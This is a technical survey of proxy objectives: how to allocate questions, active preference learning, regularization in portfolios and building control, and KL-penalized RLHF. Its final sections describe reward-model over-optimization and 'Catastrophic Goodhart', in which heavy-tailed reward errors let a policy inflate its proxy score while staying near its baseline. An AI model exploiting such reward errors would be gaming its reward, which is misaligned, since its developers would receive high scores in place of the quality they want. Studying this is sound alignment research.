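A designer who applies the rule to the wrong type of error does about 37 times worse than one who ignores curvature and divides the questions equally. A designer who doesn't know which type to expect should ask mostly about the two extremes, as in the third row.

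These divisions assume that the proxy has the same curvature as true utility. If the proxy's curvature in direction i is kᵢ instead of λᵢ, the best number of questions to ask about the slope in that direction is proportional to σᵢ√λᵢ/kᵢ. For a given σᵢ, this number is largest where the proxy is nearly flat and true utility curves sharply.

### Experiments designed for a task

Engineers have a similar problem when they must control a machine they do not fully understand. In *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) consider machines whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control inputs, plus noise. An engineer experiments for T steps, with limited average input power, and then chooses a controller. A good controller keeps a quadratic cost low, such as a weighted sum of squared position errors and squared motor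 effort.

Wagenmaker and colleagues calculate how much the cost rises if the engineer designs the controller for slightly wrong parameters. The second derivatives of this extra cost form a matrix that they call the model-task Hessian. It already includes the effect of each error on the controller, so the engineer doesn't have to classify errors as target or slope errors. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the extra cost after the experiment is

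(noise variance/T) × tr(model-task Hessian × Γ⁻¹)

where Γ describes how strongly the experiment varied each combination of states and inputs.

The engineer can't calculate this matrix in advance because it depends on the unknown parameters. The algorithm, TOPLE, therefore works in rounds. It starts with random inputs, estimates the parameters, and chooses the next inputs to minimize the formula as if the estimates were correct. Each round is twice as long as the last. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, for a stable machine and a long enough experiment, no other method can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

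In one example, a machine has d components that behave identically, but errors in one of them increase the loss much more than errors in the others. The extra loss with TOPLE does not grow with d. It grows in proportion to d with experiments designed to learn every parameter equally well, and to d² with the best random inputs. In simulations of 60,000 steps, TOPLE did better than these alternatives, even though they planned their inputs using the true parameters and TOPLE had to estimate them.

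The results also show that keeping costs as low as possible during the experiment slows learning. An engineer who does this soon uses nearly the same inputs as the best controller would, and so learns little about the alternatives. The extra cost of the final controller then falls no faster than 1/√T, instead of 1/T.

*Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) applies the idea to Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. Its proposed experiment concentrates on secondary schools and gives large subsidies to a small group. This makes it easier to see which pupils respond most to extra money. In the cases with the largest gains, the proposed design reduced expected regret by 50–70% compared with the original experiment. The same method was used to choose the final policy from both sets of data, so the improvement came from the data.

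In both cases, the researchers knew their goal and had to learn how the world would respond. A designer who is still learning what people want has a harder problem, because the answers also determine which questions matter.

### Asking only what could change the plan

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for this harder problem. In the opening example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. The map has four items, but the robot can move only four steps, and only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask about only two of the four items, the apple and the corn.

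The method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It draws several from this distribution and finds a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each. It then selects the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, and chooses the question that should reduce that uncertainty most. A question about something that affects both policies equally does not help, however uncertain the answer is.

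In one test, two simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions chosen by the new method, the remaining loss was 2.4 for one robot and 2.2 for the other, compared with 11.8 and 15 when the questions were random. Asking wherever the reward was most uncertain did slightly worse than asking at random. The new method's model of the reward was accurate where the choice of policy depended on it, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

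The improvement required about 40 hours of computation per run, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the simpler methods. The results on eight standard robot tasks were less consistent. The method learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few of the tasks. A program answered all the questions, so the tests do not show how well the method performs when people make mistakes in their answers.

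Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward model learned this way may not work well in other environments. With a larger battery, the food-collecting robot might be able to reach the pear, which it had never asked about.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) derives a similar principle for learning from recorded behaviour. Ideally, the questions would reduce uncertainty about the situations that the best policy would encounter. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so the method selects questions about situations that can lead to outcomes that currently look valuable. It needed fewer answers than competing methods to perform well.

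### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, apply the general form of the allocation rule to language models. They choose comparisons to minimize ½ tr(GI⁻¹), where I is the information the comparisons provide about the weights in the reward, and G measures how much an error in each weight would change the trained model's behaviour. For example, if all the responses the model is likely to give are equally polite, an error in the weight on politeness has no effect, and G is zero in that direction.

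Developers often use other language models as judges because human annotators are expensive. If a judge favours long answers, developers learn little about what people want from a comparison in which the better answer is also longer. Du and colleagues therefore subtract the information that the judge's bias could explain. In tests with 17 judges and data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, this correction reduced their measure of regret by 29.1%. Both the corrected and uncorrected designs used G, so the figure does not measure the benefit of weighting errors by their effect on behaviour.

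*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a much larger saving. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each prompt, their system generated 16 responses and requested a comparison of the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagreed most about the likely winner. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this system matched a conventional method that used 200,000. The thousandfold saving projected at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

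A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided the answers in these experiments. The choice of questions accounted for only part of the saving, because the new method also updated the model continuously, while the conventional one collected all its comparisons before training. A version that updated continuously but compared random pairs did much better than the conventional method. Disagreement between networks shows where an answer would be informative, but not how much an error there would matter.

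Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from selecting comparisons for models with up to 7 billion parameters, even though selection made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Selection did help one small model, Gemma-2B, when the goal was to make it less harmful. With random comparisons, some training runs damaged the model's general abilities, and its average accuracy on standard tests fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, whereas it hardly changed with selected comparisons.

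Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which chose the prompts with the most unpredictable responses and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. If those predictions are right, the answers are nearly certain under the Bradley–Terry formula, so the comparisons provide very little information. The result is therefore weak evidence against rules that select informative pairs.

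D-optimality, which favours questions that fill gaps in the information about the weights, performed well early on in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) but then improved little, because that version did not use earlier answers to choose new questions. Shen and colleagues, whose version retrained the reward model after each batch, got better results from smaller batches. Both findings favour asking a few questions at a time and using the answers to choose the next ones. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), cautions that such methods often rely on a local approximation of the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good it is.

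### Should the stakes be part of the training loss?

A designer who knows that some errors are especially harmful could also penalize them more heavily during training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues tested this common practice in *Misaligned by Design* (2025). Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A designer could give pneumonia cases 99 times the weight when training a model to read chest X-rays, or could train the model without weights, then multiply each predicted probability by its weight and rescale the results to add up to 1. With only two possible diagnoses, pneumonia or no pneumonia, the second method turns a predicted pneumonia probability of 5% into 84%, and the system flags every patient whose original prediction was above 1%.

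Autor and colleagues compared the two options using deep neural networks that diagnosed chest X-rays and vision transformers, a newer type of network, that classified photographs from the CIFAR collections. For the photographs, the extra weight was on the class hardest to recognize. Both columns below show weighted losses, averaged over five runs.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss with weights in training | Loss with weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Improvement in final classifications |
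|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cats (10 classes) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees (100 classes) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Training without the weights gave better probabilities in every case, even by the weighted measure that the other models were trained to minimize. The final classifications improved much less, and in two cases not at all, because a better probability often leads to the same decision.

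Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two parts of training: learning how likely each class is and choosing what to predict. Weights improve the choice but can reduce how much learning the probabilities lowers the loss. With the 99-to-1 weights, the best prediction is 92% for a patient whose true probability of pneumonia is 10%, and 99% for one whose true probability is 50%, so telling these patients apart lowers the loss only a little. In a group with equal numbers of both, separating them lowers the loss by only about a thirteenth as much as it would under equal weights with the same total.

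Distinguishing those two patients would not change the decision, since both are far above the 1% threshold. But the X-ray features that distinguish them probably also help with cases closer to the threshold, so a model that is rewarded little for learning those features will do worse on those cases too.

Another, simpler cause may be that the model learns mostly from a small part of the data. Cats make up a tenth of the images in the ten-class collection but receive 92% of the total weight. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because, if it were right, the unweighted model should win even without the final adjustment, and it did not. This objection is not strong, because inflated probabilities score better on the weighted measure, so a model without the adjustment would score badly whatever the cause.

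These results are compatible with using the stakes to decide which data to collect. Wagenmaker and colleagues use the stakes to plan the experiment and choose the controller, but estimate the parameters by ordinary, unweighted least squares. Weights in training can also help, as losses based on decisions did in two of the three tasks that Shah and colleagues studied. They are most likely to help when a model is too simple to predict everything well.

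### Can experiments determine every parameter?

A designer could look for questions that make every direction easy to measure, instead of concentrating on the stiff ones. Biologists have debated this approach for the 48-parameter model of rat cells, whose parameters were only loosely determined by the original data.

*The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2010 argument by Apgar and colleagues that better experiments could determine all 48 parameters. Apgar's team searched more than 160,000 possible experiments, which combined different doses of growth factors with changes to the cells' proteins. They looked for a set that would maximize the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. Five experiments, which the team simulated but did not carry out, were enough to estimate every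 parameter to within 10%. Each experiment alone left some combinations of parameters undetermined, but these combinations differed between experiments.

White and colleagues replied that the simulation assumed the model was correct. The model's formula for the speed of an enzyme reaction is an approximation, so they built a more detailed model to stand in for real cells. It has 70 parameters, and in it the enzyme first binds to a substance and then converts it. When they fitted the simpler model to data from optimally chosen experiments, they could estimate its parameters accurately, but its predictions were worse than before. They found the same problem in models of DNA repair.

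The cause is the even spread of eigenvalues in sloppy models. When White and colleagues fitted the detailed model to data like the original measurements, there was no clear gap between the 48 largest eigenvalues and the other 22. Experiments that make the simple model's flattest directions measurable can therefore also make the missing details matter. Fitting the simple model then distorts its parameters to compensate for those details.

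The same could happen to a designer writing an objective for an office. To measure how much people dislike fan noise, the designer might run the fans at full speed, where the noise is impossible to ignore. But at that speed the fans also blow papers off desks. If the objective has no term for draughts, the designer will attribute the complaints to noise and give noise too much weight at ordinary speeds.

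Under Apgar's criterion, every parameter is worth knowing, whereas the square-root rule assigns little effort to a flat direction unless errors there are large or the final decision depends on it. The square-root rule therefore makes the designer less likely to ask about extreme settings for no practical reason. But if the optimizer might choose those settings, a poor fit there is useful evidence that the objective is missing something. White and colleagues recommend comparing several models with different levels of detail instead of trying to estimate every parameter of a single model.

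## How does a regularizer add curvature where the proxy is flat?

However well a designer chooses the questions, the answers leave some slope error, and where the proxy is nearly flat even a small slope error can move the outcome a long way. A regularizer limits that movement by penalizing distance from a trusted baseline, x0, such as the settings a building already uses. In the simplest version, the optimizer maximizes

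V(x) − (ρ/2)‖x − x0‖²

where ‖x − x0‖² is the squared distance from the baseline and ρ is the strength of the penalty.

The penalty has a curvature of ρ in every direction, so it changes the proxy's curvature matrix from K to K + ρI, where I is the identity matrix. If the proxy's curvature in some direction is 0.01, a slope error of 0.1 moves the outcome by 10. With ρ = 1, the curvature is 1.01 and the same error moves the outcome by only about 0.1. But the penalty also pulls the outcome towards x0, which is usually not the best outcome either.

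### How strong should the penalty be?

Suppose that H and K have the same eigenvectors, so that we can treat each direction separately. In one direction, let h be the curvature of true utility, k the curvature of the proxy, g the slope error and b = x0 − x* the baseline's own error. At a distance δ from x*, the slope of the proxy is g − kδ and the slope of the penalty term is −ρ(δ − b). They cancel at

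δ = (g + ρb)/(k + ρ)

This is a weighted average of two misses, g/k for the proxy alone, with weight k, and b for the baseline, with weight ρ.

If the slope error averages zero, has standard deviation σ and is unrelated to b, then

expected welfare loss ≈ ½h(σ² + ρ²b²)/(k + ρ)²

A stronger penalty reduces the part that comes from σ and increases the part that comes from b. Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives the best strength:

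ρ = σ²/(kb²)

True curvature, h, does not appear in this formula because it multiplies both parts equally. The best strength weights each miss in inverse proportion to its expected square, as a scientist would when combining two independent measurements of unequal quality. The combination halves the expected loss when the proxy and the baseline are equally far off, but it barely improves on the closer one when the other is much further off.

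With h = 1, σ = 0.1 and b = 1, the expected loss without a regularizer is 50 where the proxy's curvature is 0.01. The best regularizer strength is 1, which reduces the loss to 0.495. Staying at the baseline would give a loss of 0.5, so the regularizer prevents the large loss but extracts almost no useful information from the proxy.

Where the proxy's curvature is 1, the unregularized loss is only 0.005, and a regularizer of strength 1 raises it to 0.126. A single strength used for both directions has to be a compromise.

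| Strength of the penalty | Loss where k = 0.01 | Loss where k = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.005 | 50.005 |
| 0.01 | 12.6 | 0.005 | 12.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.826 | 0.008 | 0.835 |
| 0.35 | 0.511 | 0.036 | 0.548 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.126 | 0.621 |
| No movement from the baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 in the first direction, 0.01 in the second | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.500 |

The best single strength is about 0.35, but it makes the loss in the second direction seven times as large as it would be without a regularizer, because it holds back an optimizer that was already nearly right in that direction.

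Too strong a penalty can never lead to a larger loss than staying at the baseline, but too weak a penalty can lead to a loss as large as with no regularizer. A designer who trusts the baseline and doesn't know how flat the proxy is should therefore choose a strong penalty.

### Setting a separate strength for each direction

A designer can replace the penalty with ½(x − x0)ᵀR(x − x0), where R is a matrix that assigns a different strength to each direction. The proxy's curvature matrix then becomes K + R. To set R, the designer needs k, σ and b for each direction. A computer can calculate k from the proxy, but the designer has to estimate σ and b by judgement. The baseline's error, b, is especially hard to estimate because it is measured from x*, which nobody knows.

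Rough guesses are enough to set the strength, because errors in it matter no more than errors in curvature do under the square-root rule for dividing questions. If the strength in some direction is wrong by a factor of 2, the expected loss there is at most 12.5% above its minimum. If it is wrong by a factor of 100, the loss can be 25 times the minimum, as it is with a strength of 1 in the second direction of the table.

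Statisticians met this problem when they tried to estimate the separate effects of variables that rise and fall together. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed adding a small positive number to each diagonal entry of the matrix that least squares has to invert. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that matrix, αᵢ is the true coefficient along eigenvector i and σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, the expected squared error of their estimates is the sum, over all directions, of

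(σ²λᵢ + ρ²αᵢ²)/(λᵢ + ρ)²

Apart from a constant factor, this is the regularized loss with a baseline of zero and a slope error whose variance is σ²λᵢ. The best strength in each direction is σ²/αᵢ², which doesn't depend on the curvature λᵢ. Flat directions need no extra penalty here, because the noise in the slope is also smaller there. The same strength suits every direction if the true coefficients are all about equally far from zero.

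Whether a uniform penalty is sensible depends on where the slope errors come from. When an investor forecasts returns from past averages, the variance of the slope error is proportional to the curvature, as in ridge regression. When a programmer gets the price of electricity wrong, the error is unrelated to curvature, and the best penalty strength can differ enormously between directions.

Hoerl and Kennard also proved that some positive strength always gives a lower total error than none. As ρ rises from zero, the error due to noise falls immediately, while the error due to the baseline grows with ρ², so it is negligible at first. The same argument applies to the welfare loss if slope errors average zero. The proof does not give a usable value for the strength, because the range it guarantees depends on the largest true coefficient.

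To set a separate strength for each direction, Hoerl and Kennard suggest putting the estimated coefficients into σ²/αᵢ², then repeating the calculation with the improved estimates. The first round is weakest in very flat directions, where regularization is most needed. The estimated coefficient there is mostly noise and far too large, so the formula gives a strength of only about λᵢ, which roughly halves the error.

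Their paper also gives a Bayesian interpretation. The ridge estimate is the best guess of someone who believed, before seeing the data, that the coefficients were normally distributed around zero with variance σ²/ρ. A strong penalty corresponds to confidence that the true coefficients are near that baseline of zero.

### Why a ban on short selling can help

*Regularizing Portfolio Optimization* (2009) points out that several established methods of cleaning up risk estimates act as regularizers, even when they aren't called that. *A Unified Framework for Fast Large-Scale Portfolio Optimization* (2023) shows that, for a minimum-variance portfolio, a penalty on squared weights raises every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix by the same amount.

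For the two nearly identical assets, with a risk aversion of 2, the curvature is 0.1592 for holding more of both and 0.0008 for buying one and shorting the other. Without a penalty, when the forecast for the first asset was one point too high, the investor held 678% in the first asset and −572% in the second, and lost 3.14 points a year. A penalty of strength 0.08 on departures from an equal split raises the two curvatures to 0.2392 and 0.0808. With the same forecasts, the investor then holds 58% and 46% and loses less than 0.01 points a year.

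Bans on short selling can have a similar effect. They often helped in practice, even though Green and Hollifield had argued in 1992 that the truly best portfolio contains large short positions when a single factor drives most share prices. *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* (Jagannathan and Ma, 2003) shows that, for an investor who wants only to minimize variance, the best portfolio under the ban is also the best unrestricted portfolio for an altered covariance matrix. The alteration lowers the covariances of the stocks that the optimizer would otherwise short. These stocks have unusually high estimated covariances, which are more likely to be overestimates.

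For example, suppose an investor estimates volatilities of 20% and 30% for two stocks and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The portfolio with the lowest estimated variance has 164% in the first stock and −64% in the second. If short selling is banned, the investor puts everything in the first stock. They would choose the same portfolio without the ban if they had estimated a correlation of 0.80 and a volatility of 25% for the second stock.

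| True correlation | Best possible risk | Risk with the ban | Risk without the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17.6% | 20% | 17.6% |
| 0.75 | 19.8% | 20% | 22.3% |

In the second row the ban is wrong, because the best portfolio has a short position of 12.5%. But it still helps, because the investor would otherwise have shorted five times too much. If the estimate is accurate, as in the first row, the ban only does harm.

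Jagannathan and Ma found that, on real returns, the plain sample covariance matrix with a ban on short selling did almost as well as more sophisticated estimates of risk.

### Limits on the size of positions

A complete ban on short selling is a crude regularizer because its strength is fixed. In *A Generalized Approach to Portfolio Optimization*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and colleagues (2007) tested two adjustable constraints. One limits the sum of the absolute weights, which caps total short positions. A limit of 1 is the same as a ban, and a limit of 1.6 allows short positions of up to 30% of wealth. The other limits the sum of the squared weights. When the weights must add up to 1, this limits the squared distance from an equal split and has the same effect as adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance matrix.

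They set each limit by cross-validation. From ten years of monthly returns, they left out one month at a time, found the portfolio with the lowest variance in the other 119 months and recorded its return in the missing month. They chose the limit for which these returns had the lowest variance, then recorded the portfolio's return in the month after the ten years. The table gives the variance of those later returns in squared percentage points.

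| Assets | No limits | No short selling | Limit on absolute weights | Limit on squared weights | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 groups of stocks, by size and book value | 15.6 | 18.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 23.0 |
| 10 industries | 13.8 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 17.9 |
| 25 groups of stocks, by size and book value | 14.3 | 17.6 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 24.9 |
| 48 industries | 18.6 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 13.7 | 22.1 |
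| 500 individual stocks | 10.4 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 16.9 |

The limit on squared weights helps more as the number of assets grows. It reduces variance by 0%, 3%, 9%, 26% and 37% in the five rows, though the improvement for ten industries could easily be due to chance. We would expect this pattern from the regularized loss formula. With 6 assets, ten years of data determine the covariances well. With 500 assets and only 120 months, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 381 directions, so the proxy is flat in those directions.

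The ban on short selling increased variance by about a fifth in both sets of stocks grouped by size and book value, where short positions were evidently real hedges. The adjustable limits avoided this increase because cross-validation could relax them. They also did better than the equal split in every row, so the proxy here contained a lot of information that the equal split lacked.

These portfolios ignore expected returns. A portfolio that also used past average returns, without any limits, did very badly on the 48 industries. Its monthly returns had a standard deviation of 62%, and it traded about 106 times its own value every month.

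With another version of the limit on squared weights, tuned to maximize the most recent month's return, the portfolio had Sharpe ratios of 0.29 to 0.47 and beat the equal split on all five data sets. But it traded 102% to 363% of its value each month, compared with 2% to 6% for the equal split, and the Sharpe ratios do not include trading costs. DeMiguel, Garlappi and colleagues (2009) conclude in their article of the same title that such portfolios often have higher Sharpe ratios than the alternatives.

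Much of the benefit comes from choosing the penalty's strength well. In *Data-driven integration of norm-penalized mean-variance portfolios* (2021), penalties whose strength the user chose reduced the variance of later returns by 0% to 7% on average, while penalties fitted to data reduced it by 9% to 14%. One of the penalized models did not reduce variance.

### Which baseline?

A penalty has a baseline even if nobody chose one. *Robust Asset Allocation for Robo-Advisors* (Bourgeron, Lezmi and Roncalli, 2018) shows that a penalty on squared weights, with no stated target, pulls the portfolio towards an equal split if the weights must add up to 1, and towards holding nothing if they don't have to. A penalty on a building's thermostat setting, instead of on changes to it, would have a baseline of 0 °C.

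They suggest using a market benchmark, a simple rule such as an equal split, or last period's holdings as the baseline for a portfolio. Using last period's holdings reduces trading but also preserves old mistakes. For language models, the penalty is usually a KL penalty, and the baseline is normally the model as it was before training on the reward.

The regularized portfolio is a weighted average of the optimizer's choice and the baseline, with different weights in different directions. As the regularizer gets stronger, the portfolio returns to the baseline first along the flattest directions, while it is still close to the optimizer's choice along the stiffer ones. As a result, an individual holding may not move steadily towards its baseline. In a four-asset example from Bourgeron and colleagues, the second asset's share first falls and then rises as the strength increases.

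A regularizer with one parameter can't add curvature without also pulling the solution harder towards the baseline. *Two is better than one* (2022) separates the two effects by using one parameter to stabilize the covariance matrix and another to move the resulting portfolio towards a chosen target. In most of its simulations and tests on real data, using both parameters worked better than using only the second.

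The formula for the best strength assumes that slope errors are as likely to be positive as negative. When a proxy leaves something out, its slope error has a predictable sign, and the direction of the baseline's error then matters as much as its size. Take the office that divides 10 kilowatts between cooling and fresh air, where the best split is 5 and 5 but an optimizer whose proxy counts only cooling cuts off the fresh air completely. With a penalty of strength 0.2 on changes in cooling power, the result depends on the baseline:

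| Baseline (cooling, air) | Loss at the baseline | Regularized choice (cooling, air) | Loss after optimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | 0.041 | 5, 5 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 0 | 5.85, 4.15 | 0.030 |
| 6, 4 | 0.041 | 6.74, 3.26 | 0.129 |

In the first row, the errors in the proxy and the baseline happen to cancel. In the third row, the baseline already has too much cooling and the proxy pushes it further in the same direction, so no penalty is strong enough to make optimizing worthwhile. The two errors are likely to share a direction when the same oversight shaped both the old settings and the new objective. A penalty that is too weak doesn't prevent the disaster. With a baseline of 5 and 5 and a strength of 0.02 or less, the optimizer still cuts off the fresh air.

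### Measuring distance in the wrong coordinates

The curvature added by a penalty on distance from the baseline depends on the units used to measure that distance. Suppose a room's proxy is almost flat in humidity, with a curvature of 0.0004 per squared percentage point, and has a slope error of 0.02 per percentage point. Without a regularizer, the humidity drifts by 50 percentage points. If the programmer records humidity in percentage points, a penalty of strength 1 centered on the correct humidity reduces the drift to 0.02 points. If the programmer records it as a fraction, the same strength adds a curvature of only 0.0001 per squared percentage point, and the humidity still drifts by 40 points.

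One way to avoid this is to tie the penalty to a natural scale for each setting. Bourgeron and colleagues describe a version that penalizes each asset in proportion to its own variance, so changing an asset's units changes its penalty to match. At strength 1, this penalty halves every correlation, so the correlation between the two nearly identical assets falls from 0.99 to 0.495. Relative to the direction of holding more of both, the curvature of the long-short direction rises from 1/199 to about a third.

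A regularizer can also use the whole covariance matrix, by penalizing the variance of the difference between the portfolio and its benchmark. Fund managers call the square root of this variance the tracking error, and many have to limit it. This penalty multiplies every curvature by the same factor, so it adds least where the proxy is flattest. If it doubles every curvature, the investor with the 678% and −572% positions ends up halfway between those positions and an equal split, at 364% and −261%. This helps to explain why Bourgeron and colleagues find that the Black–Litterman model, a popular method that starts from a benchmark, has the same drawbacks as Markowitz's, even though they regard a benchmark or a limit on tracking error as a form of regularization.

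Some penalties add no curvature in a dangerous direction. For example, a penalty on the square of the total amount invested discourages an investor from buying more of both assets. But buying one and shorting an equal amount of the other leaves the total unchanged, so even a very strong penalty doesn't limit this long-short position. Bourgeron and colleagues trace this form of penalty to Philippe Jorion, whose full method does limit such positions because it also moves the return forecasts closer together.

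The same problem arises if the penalty leaves out something the optimizer controls. If the regularizer for an office's climate controller covers only temperature and humidity, the controller can still close the fresh-air vents without penalty. A penalty on changes to all the settings, including the vents, would discourage this even if the designer never thought about stale air.

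## What do regularizers achieve in training language models?

Chatbot developers also penalize distance from a trusted baseline, but they measure it in probabilities. Their language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. The developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train it to give responses that a reward model scores higher.

A language model gives every possible response y a probability, π(y), and researchers call the whole set of probabilities a policy. The baseline, π₀, is usually the model as it was before this stage. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

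KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π

Training maximizes the average score minus β·KL(π‖π₀), where π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the baseline policy, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the model always gives a response that the baseline gives 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

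The average score is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so it has no curvature as a function of them. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the top-scoring response, even if another response scored almost as high.

### What a wrong reward costs

Let r(y) be the true reward for a response. The policy that maximizes average true reward minus the penalty is

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

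where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the baseline cancels, and the value of any policy π is

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero for π* itself. If the reward model is wrong and training reaches the best policy for the wrong reward, π̂, then

loss = β KL(π̂‖π*)

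This is exact for errors of any size. If the reward model's score is r + e and the error e is small compared with β, the loss is approximately

Var(e)/(2β)

where the variance is over responses drawn from π*. This is the formula for slope errors, ½ gᵀH⁻¹g, in another form. The penalty gives each response's probability a curvature of β/π*(y), and the slope error is e. The variance appears instead of the average squared error because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

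A reward model that overrates every response by five points does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Errors that differ between likely responses are harmful, and for a given variance, halving β doubles the loss. Errors on very unlikely responses matter little while they are small, but a large one can make an unlikely response common, because an error of e multiplies the response's odds by exp(e/β).

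Suppose a model can give two responses, and the baseline gives each equally often. The good response has a true reward of 1 and the bad one 0, but the reward model overrates the bad one.

| β | Loss if overrated by 0.2 | Fall in true reward | Loss if overrated by 1.2 | Fall in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.325 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.0003 | 0.844 | 0.881 |

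The larger error makes the reward model rank the bad response first, so the outcome gets steadily worse as the penalty weakens. The smaller error leaves the ranking correct, so even a very weak penalty does almost no harm.

We should be careful with the formula because it treats the penalty as part of what people value, and so gives a policy credit for staying close to the baseline. Most people care only about the reward, which falls by ten times the calculated loss in the first row of the table. Because the policy π* maximizes reward minus the penalty, a small error can change the reward alone by a first-order amount, just as a near-rational firm's small mistake can change national output.

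In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) use the same structure to work out how many human ratings a developer needs. They prove that the loss is at most the average squared error divided by β. (Their formula for the exact loss omits a factor of about ½ for small errors, but this does not affect the bound.) As the number of ratings n grows, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and so does the loss. Earlier analyses bounded the loss by the typical error, which shrinks only as 1/√n. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore takes about 10 times as many ratings, rather than 100 times as many.

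Zhao and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor when the target loss is small enough. Their guarantee assumes the baseline's responses are varied enough that a reward model accurate on them is also reasonably accurate on the trained model's responses. The guarantee is for reward minus the penalty, so reward alone may not improve as fast.

### When the score rises and quality falls

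Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide the standard evidence on over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimized language models against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

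The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the baseline, the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score therefore peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

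Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. When they varied the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the baseline. At a given distance, a penalized model had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The same rise and fall occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods, which train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the problem.

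If the reward model's score were true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, true reward would rise on average with the score, so noise of this kind cannot explain the fall in true reward. With equal variances, half of any gain in the score would, on average, be a gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution, or that something else is going wrong.

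### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely when very large errors are too common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose that the baseline scores above t with probability 1/t² and that a policy raises this probability to 10/t. The average score then rises by about 10 or more, because the policy scores above t with probability 10/t. With t = 10,000, the policy gives a response scoring above t once in 1,000 times, and its KL divergence from the baseline is only about 0.01. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is below 0.0002. If the baseline's probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, raising it to 10/t would produce a divergence of about 10, however large t was.

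A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the baseline. If true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly more useful than the baseline, because it behaves almost identically. The formula β KL(π̂‖π*) does not apply here because Z is infinite for the wrong reward and no best policy π̂ exists.

The outlook is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty then raises true utility without limit, provided true utility is also light-tailed and unbounded above.

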